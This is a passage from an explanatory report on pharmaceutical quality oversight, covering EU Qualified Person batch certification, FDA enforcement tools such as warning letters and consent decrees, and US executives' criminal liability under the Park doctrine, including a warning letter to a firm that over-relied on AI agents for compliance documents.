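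A refusal in Ireland would also raise doubts about the half of the batch sent to the US. If the QP is right that the low result was genuine, it applies equally to the tablets already in US hospitals. The US quality unit would have to consider the QP's reasons, since its duty to investigate does not end when a batch ships. But the QP has no general duty to tell the FDA about the refusal, and the company might treat it as only a European problem.

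### How certification fares on the four questions

A QP can refuse to certify a batch, and a chief executive cannot lawfully sign instead, because the annex allows certification only by a QP of a manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation. However, the annex does not prevent a company that employs several QPs from asking another one after the first has refused. An open-minded second opinion may be useful, but a manager who knows which QP is more accommodating can get the desired answer without overruling anyone.

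The directive does little for a QP who refuses to certify a batch, beyond keeping the 1975 rule on reporting an unexpected replacement. French law goes further and requires a company's responsible pharmacist to inform the medicines agency of a disagreement with management about rules that protect public health. The pharmacist can therefore tell an insistent manager that the law requires them to report the dispute. In a country without such a rule, a QP who goes to the authority does so by choice, and the employer may well see that as disloyal.

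When a QP approves a bad batch, the register shows who did it. The QP can defend the decision by showing that they had good reason to rely on other people's work. That defence seems fair when a plant has deceived the QP, but a QP who asked few questions may also try to use it. Articles 48 to 52 place no matching personal duty on the manager who pressed for the signature. The company must give the QP the means to do the job, but a manager can meet that obligation on paper and still make clear that they want the batch approved.

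The register that inspectors can read records approved batches and need not include refused ones, so an inspector who wants to know how often a QP has refused a batch, and what happened next, must search other files. For vaccines and blood products, a member state may require the company to submit samples of each batch to an official laboratory before sale. The February 2026 compromise text keeps this power and normally gives the laboratory 30 days to finish. For most other medicines, no public authority examines the batch before sale.

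The reform may make it easier for outsiders to see the pressure that a shortage puts on batch release. Its shortage rules, which include duties to notify the authorities and prepare prevention plans, apply six months after entry into force, according to Loyens & Loeff, so they begin in June 2027. An authority that already knows a drug is scarce has reason to look more closely at how a company released a doubtful batch of it.

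## How the FDA enforces quality rules against companies

In both systems the company pays the person or department that approves its batches, so the regulator's response to bad approvals matters a great deal. In the United States, the FDA usually starts with an inspection, and most cases end there. When the problems are serious, it can publish a warning letter, stop imports, or ask a court to seize medicines or halt production. Barr fought its case in court, but most companies agree to a consent decree, a court order that sets conditions for continuing to operate and often binds named managers as well as the company.

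| Step | Who decides | What it costs the company | How public it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | FDA picks the site and classifies the result | Staff time; a bad classification can hold up new approvals | FDA publishes final classifications |
| Form 483 (list of observations) | The investigators on site | The work of answering and correcting | FDA publishes some, often much later |
| Warning letter | FDA | Corrections, consultants, delayed approvals, worried customers | FDA publishes the letter |
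| Import alert | FDA | The US market, until FDA lifts the alert | FDA publishes the names of the firms |
| Seizure or injunction | A federal judge, at the government's request | The goods, or the right to keep producing | Court record |
| Consent decree | The company and the government agree, and a judge signs | Outside experts, halted production, sometimes hundreds of millions of dollars | Court record |

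The FDA does not have to take these steps in order. It can put a foreign plant on import alert before sending a warning letter, and some companies receive several letters without going to court.

### Inspections and Form 483

At the end of September 2025, 5,953 sites worldwide were making medicines for the US market, according to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. The FDA made 1,248 drug quality inspections in the fiscal year that ended that month, so it reached at most about one site in five. It chooses sites by risk, and a plant with a poor record or a complaint against it can expect an earlier inspection.

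Investigators who find problems leave the company a Form 483, which lists conditions that in their judgment may break the rules. The form is not FDA's final decision. The company normally has 15 working days to reply if it wants FDA to consider its response before deciding whether to send a warning letter. FDA then puts the inspection into one of three classes. Of the 1,309 inspections it classified for fiscal 2025, including 61 by foreign partner regulators, 22 percent needed no action, 60 percent called for voluntary correction, and 18 percent were "official action indicated", which means that FDA considers the violations serious enough to act on.

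Investigators cite the quality unit more than anything else. Paragraph (d) of section 211.22, on the unit's written procedures, appeared 243 times on the forms for fiscal 2025, or 8.6 percent of all 2,837 drug citations, according to GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*. RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* gives an FDA official's figure of 184 for the year before. Citations therefore rose 32 percent, but inspections rose 28 percent, so quality units probably did not get much worse. FDA's *Inspection Observations* explains that the counts leave out forms that investigators prepare by hand. The counts also mix missing paperwork with real failures of oversight, and do not show how many units approved a batch they should have rejected.

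Outsiders see only some Form 483s. FDA posts one when three or more people have asked for it or when it decides the public has a meaningful interest in it, and it withholds forms from open cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026). In October 2026 FDA announced that it would publish more of them proactively, but it gave no schedule and did not promise to release them all. A customer or patient may therefore not learn of a problem until FDA sends a warning letter.

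### Warning letters

FDA regards warning letters as a principal tool for getting companies to comply voluntarily. A warning letter is not a final decision, so a company generally cannot challenge it in court. According to FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the agency's drug centre issued 314 warning letters in calendar 2025. More than 180 concerned unapproved or misbranded drugs, many sold online, and more than 120 went to manufacturing facilities for adulterated drugs, mostly because of serious CGMP breaches.

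The consultants Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted letters by fiscal year and included biological products. They found 135 post-inspection letters in fiscal 2025, up from 111, 94 and 74 in the three years before. Sixteen concerned clinical trials. The other 119 went to manufacturers, and 62 of those letters, about half, faulted the quality unit under section 211.22, the most cited rule.

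A letter can still take a long time to arrive and have little immediate effect. FDA inspected Empower, a Houston compounding pharmacy (one that prepares its own versions of medicines), in November 2025 and sent its letter on 18 September 2026. BioSpace's *FDA slams GLP-1 compounder over risk of contaminating drugs ‘with filth’* reported that the company still listed the products in question on its website six days later. Hartmann and Oestreich mention an April 2025 letter to the same company that included problems FDA had already seen in 2022. Compounders work under somewhat different rules from ordinary manufacturers, but FDA's letters to both depend on the threat of harsher action.

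### A quality unit that relied on AI

In October 2025 FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened the production area to the outdoors. The company sold its products without testing them for harmful microbes. It also claimed that two of them, neither approved by FDA, relieved shingles and genital herpes. On 2 April 2026 FDA sent the owner, Maria Mattina, a warning letter (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026).

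FDA said the quality unit had not ensured that staff had procedures and followed them, that anyone reviewed batch records before release, or that the company had adequate production controls. The missing review is the most serious failure, because release consists mostly of reviewing the record.

The company told investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. The agents had written product specifications, procedures and the master production records that staff follow to make each batch. FDA cited section 211.22(c), which covers approval of procedures and specifications, because nobody had checked that the AI's documents were accurate and lawful. Investigators also found that the company had shipped products without validating its manufacturing process. The company replied that it did not know the law required validation because the AI agent had never told it.

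This was the first time FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet its CGMP duties, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). Earlier letters about AI dealt with whether an AI system was a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). FDA did not need a new rule because its 1978 rule applies no matter who or what drafts the procedure.

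The case is limited evidence about AI, because no AI system released a batch at Purolea and a company that had never heard of process validation would probably also have failed with a template from the internet. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for CGMP work, FDA requires an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear every output. FDA did not specify what that person must know. Purolea's worst AI problem was an omission, which a reviewer can catch only by already knowing what belongs in the document. Section 211.22 does not guarantee that knowledge, whereas a European QP would at least have had to study the subject.

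FDA's demands were modest because Purolea had already stopped production. FDA gave the company 15 working days to list the discontinued drugs, explain how it would verify the quality of those still on sale, and promise to tell FDA before resuming production. It also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. If Purolea did not correct the violations, FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction without further notice. It could also hold up approvals and export certificates, and other federal agencies might refuse the company contracts.

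### Fewer staff, more inspections

The FDA reorganised its inspection office in October 2024 and moved compliance decisions from the field to the centres that regulate each type of product. Hartmann and Oestreich report that Melissa Mendoza, who runs compliance at the centre for biological products, said in December 2025 that issuing a warning letter after an inspection now took a third of the time it used to. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but spare inspectors. Hartmann and Oestreich saw no effect from the cuts on warning letters that fiscal year.

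FDA inspections increased from 972 in fiscal 2024 to 1,248 in fiscal 2025. Almost all of the increase was in the United States, where inspections rose from 432 to 702. Some of it may come from a change in counting, because FDA included makers of medical gases in its annual report for the first time, and nearly all of them are American. Foreign inspections barely changed, from 540 to 546, although FDA had announced in May 2025 that it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

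In June 2025 FDA launched Elsa, an internal AI system that analyses complaints and past inspection results to pick out high-risk plants to inspect, according to Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025*. Under an operating agreement that took effect in October 2026, FDA can count an inspection by a trusted foreign regulator toward its own inspection duty, but not a remote review of a company's records, Arnold & Porter explain.

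The staff losses may matter more in court. The FDA depends on the Justice Department to file its lawsuits, and in 2025 the department dissolved the Consumer Protection Branch, which had long supervised FDA cases. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that many experienced lawyers and investigators left both agencies that year. One of the few drug-related injunctions that year, against AniCell Biotech and its chief executive, concerned animal medicines. If court cases become rarer still, companies will have less reason to worry about the threat of legal action in a warning letter.

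### Import alerts, seizures and injunctions

FDA can put a plant on import alert without a judge's approval. Its officers can then detain the plant's shipments at the border without examining them, and the company has to show that it has fixed the problem. FDA's head of drug compliance said the agency issued 126 import alerts in fiscal 2025, a significant increase (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA official*). Hartmann and Oestreich found 22 warning letters that FDA sent after requesting records in writing, without visiting the plant. In 20 of those cases, FDA had also put the company on import alert.

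A foreign manufacturer can thus lose its US sales based on its own paperwork, while a domestic one can keep selling after a warning letter unless the government goes to court. The court can authorise US marshals to seize particular goods, or issue an injunction ordering the company to stop certain conduct or take certain steps. Either action can be expensive for the government, which must prepare a case and may have to prove it.

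FDA can sometimes get medicines off the market without either. In March 2025 it urged Kenil Healthcare, a foreign manufacturer, to recall every product it had on sale in the United States. Kenil agreed two weeks later and began the recall on 24 April, after FDA had tried several more times to reach it. FDA then published these dates in a warning letter, which Hartmann and Oestreich see as a way to make other companies move faster.

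### How a consent decree works

The government files a complaint in federal court against the company and, often, the managers it considers responsible, such as the chief executive or the head of quality. By then the two sides have usually agreed on terms, which the judge signs as an order called a consent decree. The defendants typically admit nothing, but once the order is signed, breaching it is contempt of court for the managers as well as the company. In March 2025, a court in Maryland entered such a decree against the ice cream maker Totally Cool and its chief executive after inspectors had found *Listeria*, according to Ropes & Gray.

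A typical drug decree stops production of the affected medicines, sometimes with exceptions for those patients cannot do without. The company must hire an outside expert who has no other financial ties to it. The expert inspects the plant and certifies to FDA in writing that it meets CGMP. FDA may then do its own inspection, and the company can restart only when FDA agrees in writing. After that, an auditor inspects the plant at regular intervals, commonly for five years, and reports to both FDA and the company.

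FDA also gains the power to order the company by letter to stop production or recall products if it finds new violations. The company must normally obey first and argue in court afterwards.

US law has no ordinary civil fine for breaking the drug manufacturing rules, so the large payments have come from consent decrees. In a decree, a company may agree to give up its profits from adulterated medicines (disgorgement), pay a set amount for each missed deadline, and cover the cost of the FDA's inspections.

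In May 2002 Schering-Plough signed a consent decree and agreed to pay $500 million, the largest such payment at the time and about a quarter of its 2001 net profit. The agreement came after four years in which FDA inspected the company's plants in New Jersey and Puerto Rico 13 times and kept finding serious violations. The company had also recalled about 59 million asthma inhalers because some might have contained no active ingredient. The decree set a timetable for correcting the violations, with further payments of up to $175 million if the company fell behind.

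Genzyme's decree of May 2010 concerned one plant in Boston's Allston district, which made treatments for rare inherited diseases. In June 2009 the company had found a virus in one of the plant's production vessels and stopped work to clean the plant. That November FDA warned doctors about bits of steel, rubber and fibre in some vials. Under the decree, Genzyme paid $175 million and had to move vial filling to another site. If it missed later deadlines, it would lose 18.5 percent of its revenue from the affected products. FDA sent a warning letter about another Genzyme plant in January 2025, by which time the French company Sanofi owned the business. One letter about a different site 15 years later is weak evidence of whether the decree worked.

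The outside expert is the closest US equivalent of a QP, because the company needs a written certificate from a named, qualified individual before it can sell. But the expert arrives only after the quality unit has failed, and usually certifies the plant's systems rather than each batch. Like a QP who works as a consultant, the expert depends on the company for the fee. The expert's position is stronger in one way. The certificate goes to FDA and a court order backs it, so a manager who dismisses a difficult expert will have to explain why.

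### What the threat is worth to a company

FDA classified about 236 inspections as "official action indicated" in fiscal 2025, equivalent to about 4 percent of all sites. If a company saves $1 million a year by understaffing its quality unit and faces only this average risk, it comes out ahead on average unless official action would cost it more than $25 million. A badly run plant faces a higher risk because FDA looks for such plants. At a 20 percent risk, the break-even cost falls to $5 million.

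Whether official action costs that much depends largely on what else the company wants from FDA. In fiscal 2024 and 2025, nearly 10,000 applications for new products or changes required FDA to assess a plant. FDA delayed about 12 percent of them because of the plant, and in more than half of those cases the plant already had a bad status, final or provisional, when the company applied. Failures by quality units were among the three most common citations behind these delays. If a company expects $100 million a year in sales from a new medicine, a three-month delay loses it $25 million, which would wipe out the saving in the example.

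This pressure works without a court case and affects the revenue that executives watch most closely. It also reaches companies that hire other firms to make their medicines, because a bad inspection at the contractor can delay their products. These companies therefore have a commercial reason to consider quality units when choosing a contractor.

The FDA has much less leverage over companies that have no applications pending. Of the 135 letters that Hartmann and Oestreich analysed, 61 involved over-the-counter products, mainly pain-relief creams, hand sanitisers and sunscreens. Companies can sell most of these without individual approval, so the FDA has few applications to delay. The main risk for such a company is an import alert if it is foreign, or a court case if it is American, though court cases have become unlikely.

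The timing also encourages shortcuts, because the savings come every quarter while the penalty may come years later and fall mostly on shareholders. By then, the managers who cut the quality budget may have left. A decree that names the current chief executive does not affect a predecessor, although in rare cases prosecutors can charge individuals.

### When patients need the medicine

FDA has the least leverage over a company when nobody else can supply what it makes. The duties of its compliance staff include helping to relieve shortages that involve compliance problems, according to FDA's *Office of Compliance*. When FDA puts a plant on import alert, it sometimes exempts medicines that US patients cannot get elsewhere, and may ask for extra testing before they enter the country.

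Closing Genzyme's plant would have hurt patients more than the company's managers. Patients with Gaucher disease, in which a fatty substance builds up in the organs, depended on the company's drug Cerezyme, and some had to take lower doses or go without after a shutdown at the plant. When FDA found particles in vials of Genzyme's medicines in 2009, it left the medicines on the market and told doctors to check each vial for particles before using it. The 2010 decree allowed the plant to keep operating under an outside expert's supervision.

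Probably the best argument for payments is that taking $175 million from Genzyme penalized the company without removing any vials from the market. Patients also gained an alternative in February 2010, when the FDA approved Shire's rival treatment for Gaucher disease. Even so, the shutdown cost Genzyme more than the payment did. Sales of Cerezyme fell from about $1.2 billion in 2008 to about $800 million in 2009, before any decree.

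Managers at a sole supplier can expect FDA to hesitate before closing their plant, and may therefore put off expensive repairs. They can also cite FDA's restraint to a reviewer who is holding up a doubtful batch. But in the Genzyme case, FDA knew about the particles, warned doctors about them and later put the plant under supervision. A reviewer who quietly approves a doubtful batch provides none of those safeguards.

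## When a US executive is criminally liable for a company's violation

Warning letters and consent decrees mostly cost the company money, and its shareholders bear the loss. Managers can also be held criminally liable, even when they did not know that anything was wrong. Prosecutors rarely bring such cases, and a 2025 executive order discourages them. American judges have disagreed about the rule since 1943.

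### From a missed review to a crime

Suppose a tablet maker in New Jersey gets a failing test result that nobody investigates. A reviewer in the quality unit, behind on her work, signs the batch record without noticing, and a truck takes the tablets to Ohio. Four legal steps turn this into a crime:

1. Nobody investigated the failure or reviewed the record properly, so the company did not make the batch under CGMP.
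2. Under section 351 of title 21 of the US Code, a drug is adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls behind it do not conform to CGMP.
3. Section 331 prohibits shipping an adulterated drug across state lines, and it also prohibits causing such a shipment.
4. Section 333(a)(1) makes a breach of section 331 a misdemeanor, and it does not mention knowledge or intent.

There can be a violation even if the tablets are good and nobody was hurt. Liability is strict, meaning it doesn't require proof of knowledge, intent or negligence. Because section 331 covers causing a shipment as well as making one, it can apply to a chief executive who never saw the batch record. The court cases concern how far it applies to such a person.

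The misdemeanor carries up to a year in prison. The food and drug law limits the fine to $1,000, but a general sentencing law raises the limit to $100,000 when nobody has died, as appeals judge Diana Murphy noted in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). The crime becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison, if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead. It is also a felony if the defendant already had a final conviction under the same law, even without any intent to defraud, according to FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021). An executive convicted of one violation could therefore face up to three years in prison for a second without having known about either.

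### The president of a drug wholesaler

The Supreme Court first decided whether an officer could be guilty in this way in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label, and Joseph Dotterweich was its president and general manager. Prosecutors charged both with two counts of shipping misbranded drugs and one count of shipping an adulterated drug. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. He received a $500 fine on each count and 60 days' probation.

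An appeals court threw out the conviction because of a clause that protects sellers who hold a signed guarantee from their supplier. Normally only the company would obtain such a guarantee, so the judges concluded that Congress meant only the company to be liable if there was none. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for a five-justice Supreme Court majority, disagreed. He wrote that a company can act only through people, and that a guarantee protects everyone involved in the shipment, so the lack of one exposes them all to prosecution. If officers were immune, he argued, the penalties would be what a House committee had called a licence fee for running an illegitimate business.

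Frankfurter accepted that the law could be hard on people who had done nothing consciously wrong. But he thought Congress had chosen to place the risk of a bad drug on those who at least had a chance to find out about the problem, rather than on customers, who had none. He refused to list which employees could be guilty. Anyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment could be, and he left it to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries to decide who that was.

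Justice Frank Murphy, for the four dissenters, objected that guilt is personal and that nobody had claimed Dotterweich knew about the adulterated drug. He also argued, plausibly, that Congress had decided to spare officers, because it had deleted a clause from early drafts of the 1938 act that expressly made directors, officers and agents liable for violations they authorised, ordered or carried out. Frankfurter, for the majority, pointed to the 1906 law, which had covered individuals, and found it incredible that Congress would loosen a law it said it was strengthening. The deleted clause was itself narrower than Frankfurter's rule, because it would not have covered an officer who merely failed to notice a problem.

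### John Park's warehouses

The doctrine takes its name from a food case, *United States v. Park*. According to Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion (1975), Acme Markets had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to its president, John Park, about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found evidence of rodents in the Baltimore warehouse too, including mouse droppings beside food. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972, and the company's legal vice president told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When inspectors returned in March, the warehouse had improved, but some of the food was still contaminated.

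Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where the jury convicted him on five counts and the court fined him $50 for each. He argued that the president of a large company has to delegate and that he had given sanitation to dependable people. Under cross-examination he admitted that mostly the same people were responsible in both cities and that the system "wasn't working perfectly".

An appeals court reversed Park's conviction because the jury might have found him guilty without any wrongful action, such as gross negligence. The Supreme Court reinstated it by six votes to three. Under Burger's test, the government must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. A job title alone is not enough. Officers must look for and fix violations, but their primary duty is to set up measures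 that prevent them. Burger conceded that this was demanding and "perhaps onerous", but he thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health.

Burger approved the use of the 1970 letter as evidence against Park because it showed that Park had reason to know, before the Baltimore inspection, that he could not rely on his subordinates to keep the warehouses clean. A warning letter to the chief executive of a drug company could presumably serve the same purpose today. Even if the FDA never sues over it, the letter makes a later claim of ignorance much harder to believe.

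Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justices Marshall and Powell, agreed that a court could convict an officer who knew nothing. He accepted the negligence standard he understood the majority to require, but objected that the jury had not been told about it. The trial judge had said only that Park must have had a "responsible relation" to the situation, which Stewart thought amounted to telling jurors to convict Park if they found him guilty. The judge said he disagreed with *Dotterweich* but believed it prevented him from defining the phrase. Stewart added that although Park had paid only $250, equally vague instructions could send someone to prison in a later case.

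Burger wrote that responsibility for a violation involves "some measure of blameworthiness", but he did not say whether that meant negligence. He noted that in 1948, after *Dotterweich*, the Senate had voted to limit the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but that the change was dropped in negotiations with the House.

### The powerlessness defence

*Park* also gives officers a defence. Burger wrote that the law does not require what is "objectively impossible", so officers may argue that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. An officer who argues this must produce some evidence, and the government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the officer had that power.

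Park never asked for the jury to be told about this, so the Court did not decide whether his evidence would have been enough. Burger hinted that it would not have been. He wrote that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, it did not follow that Park was unable to prevent or quickly fix basic sanitation problems in 16 warehouses.

That comparison would not help most drug companies, because a dozen plants are more like Acme's warehouses than its shops. A chief executive who controls the quality unit's budget and can replace its head will also struggle to claim powerlessness. The defence suits events that no reasonable system would have stopped, such as one employee's carefully hidden sabotage. How much else it covers is unclear, because in hindsight almost any violation looks preventable with more inspectors and better software.

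### Prison for the DeCosters

The defendants in *DeCoster* faced prison. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. The federal government estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs, and officials traced the outbreak to the company. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the buildings and manure piled to the rafters.

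Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor as responsible corporate officers. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the government had found no evidence that they or anyone else at the company knew. The trial judge, Mark Bennett, sentenced each of them to a $100,000 fine and three months in prison.

Bennett had many reasons for his decision. Some salmonella tests of the hens and barns had come back positive since 2006, and the share of positive tests had risen, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010, when a federal rule began to require it. The DeCosters had eliminated salmonella from their Maine farms by following consultants' advice but had not effectively done the same in Iowa. Employees had bribed a government inspector to release eggs held back for poor quality, and the company had falsified food safety records. Bennett concluded that the DeCosters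 had created a workplace where employees felt comfortable breaking the rules and may have felt pressure to do so.

The appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016 by two votes to one, but the three judges wrote three different opinions:

- Judge Murphy held that the officers did not need to have known about the violation. The law does not punish officers for what their subordinates did, she reasoned, but for their own failure to prevent it. The DeCosters had been negligent, and three months was a short enough sentence to satisfy the Constitution.
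- Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because the men had been negligent. In his view *Park* requires negligence, and imprisoning an officer purely for a subordinate's act would raise serious constitutional doubts.
- Judge Arlen Beam dissented. He thought that prison requires a guilty mind, and pointed out that the company had voluntarily recalled hundreds of millions of eggs as soon as the FDA alerted it.

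The court did not have to decide whether a careful executive can go to prison, because the two judges who upheld the sentences agreed that the DeCosters had been negligent. Two of the three judges doubted that the Constitution would allow imprisoning someone who had been careful. Under their plea agreements, the DeCosters let the judge decide the facts relevant to their sentences, including negligence, on the balance of probabilities. If Gruender is right that negligence is part of the crime, an executive who goes to trial can insist that a jury find it beyond a reasonable doubt, which is considerably harder for the prosecution.

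The DeCosters asked the Supreme Court to overrule the doctrine, but in 2017 it declined to take the case (FDA Law Blog, "The Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Park Doctrine Case"). A refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, and that court's decisions bind federal judges in only seven states. FDA did not adopt Gruender's view. Five years after the lower court's ruling, it still instructed staff in its manual that a conviction requires no proof of intent "or even negligence".

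### Losing a career

The punishment that follows a drug executive's conviction may be worse than the sentence. In 2007, Purdue Frederick's president, Michael Friedman, its chief lawyer, Howard Udell, and its former chief medical officer, Paul Goldenheim, pleaded guilty to misdemeanor misbranding. The company had fraudulently marketed its painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers, but the three men denied knowing of the fraud or taking part in it, according to Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit Invalidates Lengthy Exclusion* (2012).

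The Department of Health and Human Services then excluded them from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes for twelve years. In *Friedman v. Sebelius*, their challenge to the exclusion, trial judge Ellen Segal Huvelle recorded that the department relied on their guilty pleas, which covered five and a half years of misbranding. Exclusion does not formally ban anyone from working in the industry, but RAPS, the regulatory affairs society, explains that it extends to companies that employ the excluded person. Few drug companies could therefore afford to hire one of these men.

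In July 2012 a federal appeals court ruled on the case by two votes to one. The department may exclude people convicted of a misdemeanor relating to fraud, and the majority held that this covered the three men because of the company's fraud, even though their own convictions required no proof that they knew of it. However, John Fleder's *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* (2012) reported that the court found the twelve-year term arbitrary. The department had failed to explain why the term was so much longer than in similar cases, and the law firm Mintz (2012) noted that it would get another chance to do so. Holland & Knight's headline described the exclusion as invalidated, but BioCentury's *Appeals court upholds HHS's exclusion of former Purdue execs* (2012) is closer to the substance, because the court accepted that the department could exclude the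 men.

*Friedman* makes Judge Murphy's reasoning in *DeCoster* harder to apply to drug executives. She upheld the prison terms partly because a misdemeanor does not gravely damage a person's reputation, and because nothing in the record showed that the DeCosters faced other civil sanctions. An executive who sells medicines to Medicare patients may well face such a sanction. But *Friedman* depended on the company's fraud, so a chief executive convicted over an uninvestigated test result, with no deception by anyone, could argue that the misdemeanor does not relate to fraud. FDA can also sometimes use a misdemeanor conviction to debar an individual, according to its manual.

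### Which cases the FDA recommends

FDA staff refer possible cases to the agency's criminal investigators, and the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. In March 2010, FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg told Senator Charles Grassley that the agency would write criteria for choosing misdemeanor cases, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The FDA published the criteria in early 2011.

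Under the version in the 2021 manual, staff should consider the person's position, their relationship to the violation, and whether they had the authority to prevent or correct it. Knowledge of the violation is not required, but it may be relevant. Staff should also consider whether the violation was obvious, widespread or serious, whether it harmed or could have harmed the public, and whether there was a pattern of illegal behaviour or ignored warnings. They should weigh the strength of the evidence and whether a prosecution is a sensible use of the agency's resources.

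The FDA adds that these factors do not bind it and that a case may go ahead when some are missing. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria* (2011) therefore criticized them as "not really criteria at all". The criticism is fair with regard to legal protection, since no defendant can rely on the factors in court, but they do give some idea of who is at risk. In the New Jersey example, one overlooked test result that harmed nobody would be a poor candidate for prosecution. Most of the factors would favor prosecution if inspectors had cited the plant three times for the same lapse and the chief executive had kept cutting the number of reviewers.

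### Can the head of quality be the defendant?

Burger's test depends on responsibility and authority, and he wrote that more than one employee can be liable. The lawyer Jesse Witten writes in *Pharmaceutical Industry Executives Face Enforcement Risks Under The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* that officers, managers and in-house lawyers can all be defendants. In the Purdue case, for example, the chief lawyer and a former medical chief pleaded guilty alongside the president.

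A head of quality fits the test unusually well, because the power to reject a batch is nearly always enough to prevent a bad release. The authority that lets the quality unit resist a manager also makes it harder for its head to claim to have been powerless. For example, an understaffed head of quality who signs records without reading them could have refused to sign, even over the chief executive's objection.

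The head of quality's liability does not protect the chief executive, because both can be guilty of the same violation. A chief executive who refused a written request for more reviewers can be liable because they had the authority to grant it. A head of quality who makes such requests in writing, and holds batches until the quality unit has reviewed them, has probably done everything the law can require.

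Spreading responsibility within a company can also expose more people to prosecution. The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Prosecution under the Park Doctrine* advises life-science companies to reduce the chance of prosecution by putting a compliance officer or committee in charge of their written procedures. The advice is sensible, but anyone appointed acquires some of the responsibility and authority that can make someone liable under the doctrine.

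### Punishment without fault

The main objection to the doctrine is much the same as in Justice Murphy's dissent, that people should not bear the stigma of a conviction for something they neither did nor knew about. The modern version is mostly about the size of the penalties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* summarises a brief that the Chamber filed jointly with the drug makers' association PhRMA, arguing that the Supreme Court has never approved imprisonment on a strict liability basis. An article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, made a similar case about the Purdue exclusions, which it said might amount to a lifetime ban. It argued that the courts had tolerated convictions without proof of knowledge on the understanding that the penalties would be fairly mild.

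The history partly supports them. Dotterweich and Park paid only small fines. But in 1943 another appeals court upheld a three-month prison sentence for the president of a company that had shipped adulterated eggs, so prison sentences for executives are not new.

The justification for holding executives liable without proof of knowledge is that they chose the post, are paid for it and control the risk. They can order an audit, while patients have no control. The judges in the 1943 egg case added that the law would be difficult or impossible to enforce if the government had to prove knowledge. Requiring knowledge would also give executives a reason to avoid finding out about violations, because a head of quality who brought them bad news would expose them to liability. Under *Park*, ignorance does not protect them, so they are better off hearing bad news early.

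The strength of either argument depends on what counts as powerless. The table below applies two readings to invented cases at a drug company. On the strict reading, an officer is excused only if preventing or correcting the violation was truly impossible. On Gruender's reading, the government must also prove negligence. The results are predictions, since no court has ruled on these facts.

| What happened | Strict reading | Gruender's reading |
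|---|---|---|
| A chief executive cuts the quality staff after a warning that reviews are late, and a bad batch goes out | Guilty | Guilty |
| A chief executive funds the unit well and pays for outside audits, but two analysts secretly delete failing results | Probably guilty, because software that blocks deletion was available | Probably not guilty |
| A head of quality rejects a batch, and a warehouse manager breaks into the quarantine store and ships it | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
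| A head of quality, refused extra staff, signs records without reading them | Guilty | Probably guilty, though a jury may sympathise |

The two readings clearly give different results only for a careful chief executive whose analysts are dishonest. If the strict reading is correct, the fairness objection is right in that case. Choosing the job explains why the law may demand a high standard of care from the executive, but not why an executive who met that standard should have a criminal record. On Gruender's reading, the objection is much weaker, because only people who failed to take reasonable care are convicted, and the law punishes carelessness in other fields, such as driving.

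The reply is also weaker for a head of quality than for a chief executive. Both accepted their posts, but only the chief executive sets the budget and decides who keeps their job. The law treats the power to refuse as enough to prevent a violation, and formally it is, but a head of quality may be dismissed for refusing. Nothing in *Park* suggests that fear of dismissal makes an officer powerless.

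## How often executives are prosecuted, and with what effect

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors can charge almost any drug executive who had the power to prevent a violation, but they seldom do. In *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (2022), Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim searched for every such prosecution in the drug and medical device industries since 2000. They found 13 executives from six companies, or about one executive every 21 months.

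For their article in JAMA Internal Medicine, they first collected everything citing *Park* in Westlaw, a database of US court documents, which came to 189 cases and 310 trial court documents. They then searched documents citing the food and drug law's sections on prohibited acts and penalties for phrases such as "responsible corporate", and also used Google Scholar, Justice Department press releases, industry newsletters and legal journals. They counted a case if prosecutors charged an executive with a misdemeanor because of the executive's position, or expressly relied on *Park*. They left out food companies, so the DeCosters do not appear.

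Eleven of the 13 pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the other two. Jail terms ranged from none to nine months, and fines and forfeitures from nothing to $19 million.

| Company and year | Executives | What the company did | What prosecutors alleged about the executives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue, 2007 | 3 | Marketed OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers | Only that they held responsible positions | No prison; $34.5 million in total |
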